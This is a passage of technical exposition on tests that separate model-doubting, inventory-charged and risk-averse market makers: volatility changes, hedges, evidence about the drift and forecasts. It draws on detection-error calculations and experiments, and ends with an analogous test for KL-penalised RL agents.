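A market maker who doubts the price's drift and one whose firm charges her for inventory post the same quotes as long as the market stays the same. To tell them apart, an observer has to change something that affects only one of them. The traders' equations suggest five such tests. The predictions are calculated from the models, not taken from experiments. Unless stated otherwise, they use the earlier volatility of 1 cent, doubt weight of 20 and reference model with no drift.

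The comparison also needs a third trader, who has no doubts and pays no charge but has exponential utility with a risk aversion of 20. She makes the same deduction for inventory as the other two, and several of the tests fail to rule her out.

### Change the volatility

All three traders start with a deduction of $0.001q^2$ dollars a second. As in the earlier example, doubling the volatility raises the doubting trader's deduction to $0.004q^2$, while a fixed charge stays at $0.001q^2$.

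The difference is visible in their quotes. With three shares and ten seconds left in the session, both traders used to offer to sell at 2.1 cents above the midprice. The doubting trader now asks 0.7 cents above it, while the other still asks 2.1.

A fall to 0.7 cents rules out the fixed charge but does not establish doubt about the model. The exponential-utility trader's deduction is also proportional to the price variance, so it rises to $0.004q^2$ as well. A charge proportional to the variance, like the one in the proof by Cartea and colleagues, would rise in the same way.

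### How much doubt is plausible?

An observer infers the weight of 20 from quotes, and can check whether a reasonable person could have that much doubt. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, do this with detection error probabilities. As in the earlier coin example, these are error rates, here for a statistician choosing between the reference model and the worst-case model. If the rate is high, the data give the trader little reason to dismiss the model she fears.

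The calculation is simple when the feared drift is constant. Let $g$ be the difference between the two drifts divided by the volatility, and let the statistician watch the price for $N$ seconds. Under the reference model, the log likelihood ratio is normal with mean $-g^2N/2$ and variance $g^2N$. She makes a mistake when it comes out positive, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|g|\sqrt N}{2}\right),$$

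where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error is equally likely under the other model.

For a trader who holds three shares throughout, the feared drift is −0.006 dollars a second. With $\sigma$ at 0.01, $|g|$ is 0.6.

| Shares held throughout | Feared drift (cents a second) | Error after 10 seconds | Error after 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
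| 1 | −0.2 | 38% | 16% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 17% | 0.1% |

A market maker rarely holds three shares for long. Because the drift she fears is proportional to her inventory, the error rate depends on squared inventory added up over time. If squared inventory averages 1 over a 300-second session, a statistician who sees the price and the inventory will be wrong about 4% of the time. A trader who has watched many such sessions would need some other reason to keep a weight of 20, such as a suspicion that the market has changed.

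When the feared drift varies with the state, the exact probability can be hard to compute, so Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound. For a constant drift, the bound is $\tfrac12e^{-g^2N/8}$. At three shares this gives 32% after ten seconds and 0.6% after a hundred, well above the true figures. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a simple way to compute the exact values for models of consumption with independent normal errors.

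Anderson and colleagues apply the check to investors with 200 quarters of data. In the simplest case, an investor who fears a shift of $g$ demands up to $g$ more expected return per unit of volatility. The detection error is 24% when $g$ is 0.1, 8% when it is 0.2 and 0.2% when it is 0.4. The reward estimated from US data is about 0.25 per quarter, and ordinary risk aversion explains only a small part of it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that plausible doubt could explain a substantial fraction of the reward for holding shares, but not all of it.

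### Carrying doubt to a different market

The volatility test assumed that the doubt weight stays at 20 when volatility doubles. The feared drift at three shares would then be −2.4 cents a second, and the detection error after ten seconds would drop from 17% to 3%. A noisier market alone would make the trader fear a model that is much easier to reject.

If she instead keeps the error rate at 17%, her doubt weight falls to 10, her deduction rises only to $0.002q^2$, and her selling quote in the example is 1.6 cents instead of 0.7. Anderson and colleagues draw the same distinction for theta. If it measures doubt, it should be adjusted when the environment changes how easily the models can be told apart using data, whereas risk aversion is a taste and should presumably stay fixed.

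This could make the volatility test more informative, since a coefficient of 0.002 would suggest doubt and 0.004 would suggest risk aversion. But the inference depends on an assumption about how people adjust their doubts. A doubting trader who keeps the same weight everywhere could also produce a coefficient of 0.004.

Economists routinely measure risk aversion in one setting and use the figure in another. Hansen and Miao warn against doing this mechanically with aversion to ambiguity, and note that the axioms give little guidance on how to do it properly. They consider an agent who doesn't know the growth rate of her wealth and faces a gamble over a short interval of length $\varepsilon$. If she doubts the distribution of outcomes at any given growth rate, the deduction for that doubt is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Dividing a second into more intervals then leaves the total deduction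 for that second unchanged.

The result is different if she doubts her prior, the probabilities she assigns to the possible growth rates. Over a shorter interval, a wrong growth rate does less harm, but the opponent's penalty for distorting the prior stays the same. If the prior is normal with variance $v$ and the penalty per unit of entropy is $\kappa$, the deduction for an interval of length $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon^2v/(2\kappa)$. If we ignore learning between decisions, an agent who decides ten times a second therefore deducts a tenth as much in total as one who decides once a second. The effect of her doubt shrinks to zero with the length of the intervals, even though she knows no more about the growth rate.

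Hansen and Miao prevent this by making $\kappa$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. They call the adjustment ad hoc and later say there is no perfect way to convert the parameter between environments. In *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time*, Hansen and Sargent (2011) had used detection calculations to guide a similar adjustment.

An experiment on ordering stock gives another reason for caution about the volatility test. Archankul and Thijssen (2025), in *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity*, describe a study by Ma and Aloysius (2022) in which subjects chose how much to order before they knew demand. Subjects ordered too little when they did not know the distribution of demand, and this ambiguity harmed their performance more when demand varied little than when it varied a lot. A drift-doubter with a fixed weight would instead react more to doubt in a noisier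 market. The experiment measured profits and errors, not an implied penalty, so it does not refute the model, but it gives no support for assuming that people's doubts increase with the variance.

### Offer a hedge

Suppose the market maker holds $q=3$ shares and can sell futures, contracts whose value moves one-for-one with the share price. If she holds $f$ contracts, with $f$ negative when she has sold them, a one-dollar rise in the share price changes her wealth by $q+f$ dollars. Her deduction for doubt becomes $\tfrac12\varphi_\alpha\sigma^2(q+f)^2$. Selling three contracts reduces it from 0.9 cents a second to zero.

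A trader whose firm charges her for stock still holds three shares after hedging, so she still pays 0.9 cents. While both traders keep their shares, the doubting trader would therefore pay up to 0.9 cents a second for the hedge, and the charged trader would pay nothing for it. If the hedge lasts until the session ends, their quotes also differ. The charged trader still asks 2.1 cents, while the doubting trader now asks more than the 2.6 cents that a trader with no doubts would ask, because selling a share would leave her exposed to a rising price.

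Paying for the hedge rules out the explanation that a trader dislikes holding stock itself, for example because it ties up capital. The trader with exponential utility would also pay 0.9 cents, because the hedge removes her risk.

A partial hedge can separate doubt from risk aversion if the trader trusts part of her model. Suppose half the variance of the price comes from the market and half from news about the company, and she doubts only the drift of the company's part. A hedge against market movements is then worth nothing to her, but it is worth 0.45 cents a second to the trader with exponential utility. The test works only if the observer knows beforehand which part she doubts.

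In theory, someone can prefer to hedge without showing Ellsberg's pattern. *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, by Dean and Ortoleva, studies an agent who considers a set of models for uncertain events and also treats known odds pessimistically. She prefers to hedge whether or not the odds are known. If she distorts the known odds more than the unknown ones, she may prefer to bet on the urn with unknown odds.

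### Hedging in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can offer people a hedge that removes ambiguity and compare it with hedges that reduce ordinary risk. Ahn, Choi and colleagues did this with 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (2014). Each subject made 50 decisions, each time dividing a budget among three accounts whose prices changed from one decision to the next. The computer selected one account for each decision, and the decision was worth the amount the subject had put in that account. Subjects knew that one account had a one-third chance of being selected and that the chances of the other two added up to two-thirds. At the end, each subject was paid for one decision chosen at random.

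Someone who puts equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds has a two-thirds chance of receiving that amount, so she faces no ambiguity. Risk aversion also encourages equal amounts, but in every pair of accounts. Ahn and colleagues could therefore attribute an extra tendency to equalise the amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds to ambiguity aversion.

They fitted a model to each subject's choices, with separate parameters for risk aversion, attitude to ambiguity, and general pessimism or optimism about probabilities. For 64.3% of subjects, they could not reject ordinary expected utility at the 5% level. They classified 10.4% as ambiguity averse, 2.6% as ambiguity seeking, and 24.7% as pessimistic or optimistic about probabilities in general, with some overlap between this last group and the other two. Failing to reject expected utility does not prove that a subject was indifferent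 to ambiguity, since a weak aversion could be hard to detect in 50 choices.

Some subjects chose exactly equal amounts in the two unknown accounts even though the prices differed. This fits the kinked indifference curve of a constraint agent, but a multiplier agent would almost never do it. The multiplier version of doubt is the easiest to convert into a running penalty, but it is probably the wrong one for these subjects.

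Experiments using other methods have found much more ambiguity aversion. Ahn and colleagues describe one by Halevy (2007), in which people priced bets on four urns. One urn had known odds, one had unknown odds, and two represented different kinds of compound lottery, in which one lottery determines the odds of another. About 20% of subjects behaved as if neutral towards ambiguity, compared with 83% in the portfolio experiment. Neutral subjects also tended to treat a compound lottery like a simple one with the same overall odds. Some apparent doubt about models may therefore reflect how people deal with lotteries that have several stages.

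Beliefs also complicate asset pricing, because a low price may simply mean that the buyer expects low payoffs. Li and Wilde (2021), in *Separating the Effects of Beliefs and Attitudes on Pricing under Ambiguity*, use laboratory experiments to separate the effects of beliefs, risk attitudes and ambiguity attitudes on price.

### Give evidence about the drift

Suppose the market maker receives a long, trustworthy record of prices that confirms her estimate of zero drift. If she has a fixed charge, or has exponential utility and already trusted the estimate, she has no reason to change her quotes. If she doubted the estimate, she may become less cautious, and an observer who sees this can rule out the other two types. The evidence must not change her best estimate, because a new estimate would affect all three types.

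The size of the change depends on what determines her doubt:

- If she keeps the detection error fixed, a record of 40 seconds instead of 10 halves the drift she fears at three shares. Her deduction falls from 0.9 to 0.45 cents a second.
- If she averages over the possible drifts, as the investor studied by Mueller and colleagues does, the deduction for uncertainty is proportional to the variance of her estimate. In Archankul and Thijssen's model this variance is $s/(1+st)$ after $t$ seconds, where $s$ is the initial variance and the drift is measured in units of volatility. With $s$ at 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6 cents a second, the variance after 40 seconds is 30% of what it was after ten.
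- If she has multiplier preferences with a fixed weight, the evidence changes nothing.

An unchanged quote therefore does not rule out doubt. Hansen and Miao's warning also applies here, because a parameter that described the trader before she saw the evidence may not describe her afterwards. If she receives the evidence as a faster stream of prices and revises her quotes more often, the predicted change also depends on how the observer adjusts the measure of her doubt for the shorter intervals.

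Becoming less cautious does not prove that the trader dislikes ambiguity, because Mueller and colleagues' investor, who has ordinary expected utility, also becomes less cautious. The test rules out risk aversion only if the trader already regarded the drift as known.

Some models of learning predict the opposite effect. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* finds that ambiguity increases with more data under three rules for updating beliefs. In Archankul and Thijssen's numerical results, ambiguity makes a manager adjust a cash reserve earlier, and near the target level this effect is stronger after a longer period of learning.

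An experiment with real companies gives the basic prediction some support. In *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) asked people at what price they would sell options on the returns of companies newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. New listings have no history of returns, so the effect of information is easier to see. The method separates the probabilities people assign from their attitudes to ambiguity, and also separates how much ambiguity they perceive from how much they dislike it.

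Subjects' behaviour moved towards expected utility as they received more information, but still deviated substantially from it when they had the most. They perceived a lot of ambiguity but showed little aversion to it, so the experiment is a better test of whether information reduces perceived ambiguity than of whether it makes a strongly ambiguity-averse trader less cautious.

### Ask for a forecast

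An observer could ask the trader what drift she expects, once when she owns three shares and again when she owes three. If she believes her worst case, she will answer −0.6 cents a second the first time and 0.6 the second. The trader with a fixed charge and the trader with exponential utility will both answer zero both times.

A robust trader may also forecast zero, since she can plan for a worst case without believing it. A forecast that changes sign with her position is therefore strong evidence that she believes the worst case, but a constant forecast doesn't show whether she plans for one.

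Paying the trader for an accurate forecast would make this test less informative, although experimenters often pay for accuracy to encourage careful thought. Suppose she owns three shares and receives a small bonus if her forecast is close to the price change over the next second. Forecasting a fall gives her some insurance, because the bonus is then larger when her shares lose value. A robust trader values the bonus under her worst case, so she reports −0.6 cents however small the bonus is.

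The trader with exponential utility gives the same answer. For a small bonus $b$, she chooses the forecast that maximises $E[e^{-\gamma q\,\Delta S}\,b]$, where $\Delta S$ is the price change. The exponential factor gives more weight to outcomes where the price falls. If $\Delta S$ is normally distributed, this shifts its mean by $-\gamma\sigma^2q$, again −0.6 cents. The trader with a fixed charge still reports zero, so a paid forecast of −0.6 cents can rule out the charge but not risk aversion.

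### Change the reference policy

For software trained with a KL penalty, the designer can change the reference policy and train the agent again. The best policy weights each action by $\pi_0e^{\beta r}$, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \beta\left[r(a)-r(b)\right].$$

When the reference policy's log odds change, the agent's log odds change by the same amount. The earlier agent has $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each of two actions half the time. It picks the action worth 1, rather than the one worth 0, 73% of the time. If a new reference policy picks the better action only 20% of the time, the agent will pick it 40% of the time. An agent with an entropy bonus, or one that guards against a fixed set of reward errors, has no reference policy in its objective, so it stays at 73%.

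The test cannot separate the KL penalty from the matching set of reward errors, because the limit on those errors also contains the reference policy $\pi_0$. But it makes that set a less convincing description of what the designer knows, since changing $\pi_0$ changes which errors the agent guards against without providing any information about the rewards.

Knowing the reference policy also helps an observer detect doubt about transitions. The rover with both a policy penalty and doubt took the short route 38% of the time, which gives log odds of −0.47. Because its reference policy is even and its penalty weight is 1, it must value the short route 0.47 below the long one. The stated rewards and probabilities put the short route 1 point ahead, so either doubt about the rocks or an extra dislike of hitting them must lower the short route's value by 1.47.

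The designer can separate these two explanations by halving every reward, including any dislike of rocks. If the cause is doubt, with theta at 5, the deduction falls to 0.29 and the rover takes the short route 55% of the time. If the cause is a dislike of rocks, the deduction falls only to 0.73 and the rover takes that route 44% of the time.

### What each result would rule out

| Finding | Ruled out | Still possible |
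|---|---|---|
| Doubling the volatility raises the coefficient on $q^2$ from 0.001 to 0.004 | A fixed charge on stock | Exponential utility; doubt with a fixed weight; a charge proportional to variance |
| The trader pays for a full hedge | A dislike of holding stock itself | Exponential utility; doubt; a charge on net exposure |
| Caution falls after evidence confirms the estimated drift | A fixed charge; exponential utility with a trusted drift | Doubt; ordinary risk aversion with an uncertain drift |
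| An unpaid forecast changes sign with the position | A fixed charge or exponential utility, if the forecast is honest | A trader who believes her worst case |
| The policy shifts with the reference policy | An entropy bonus; a fixed set of reward errors | A KL penalty; the set of reward errors that matches it |
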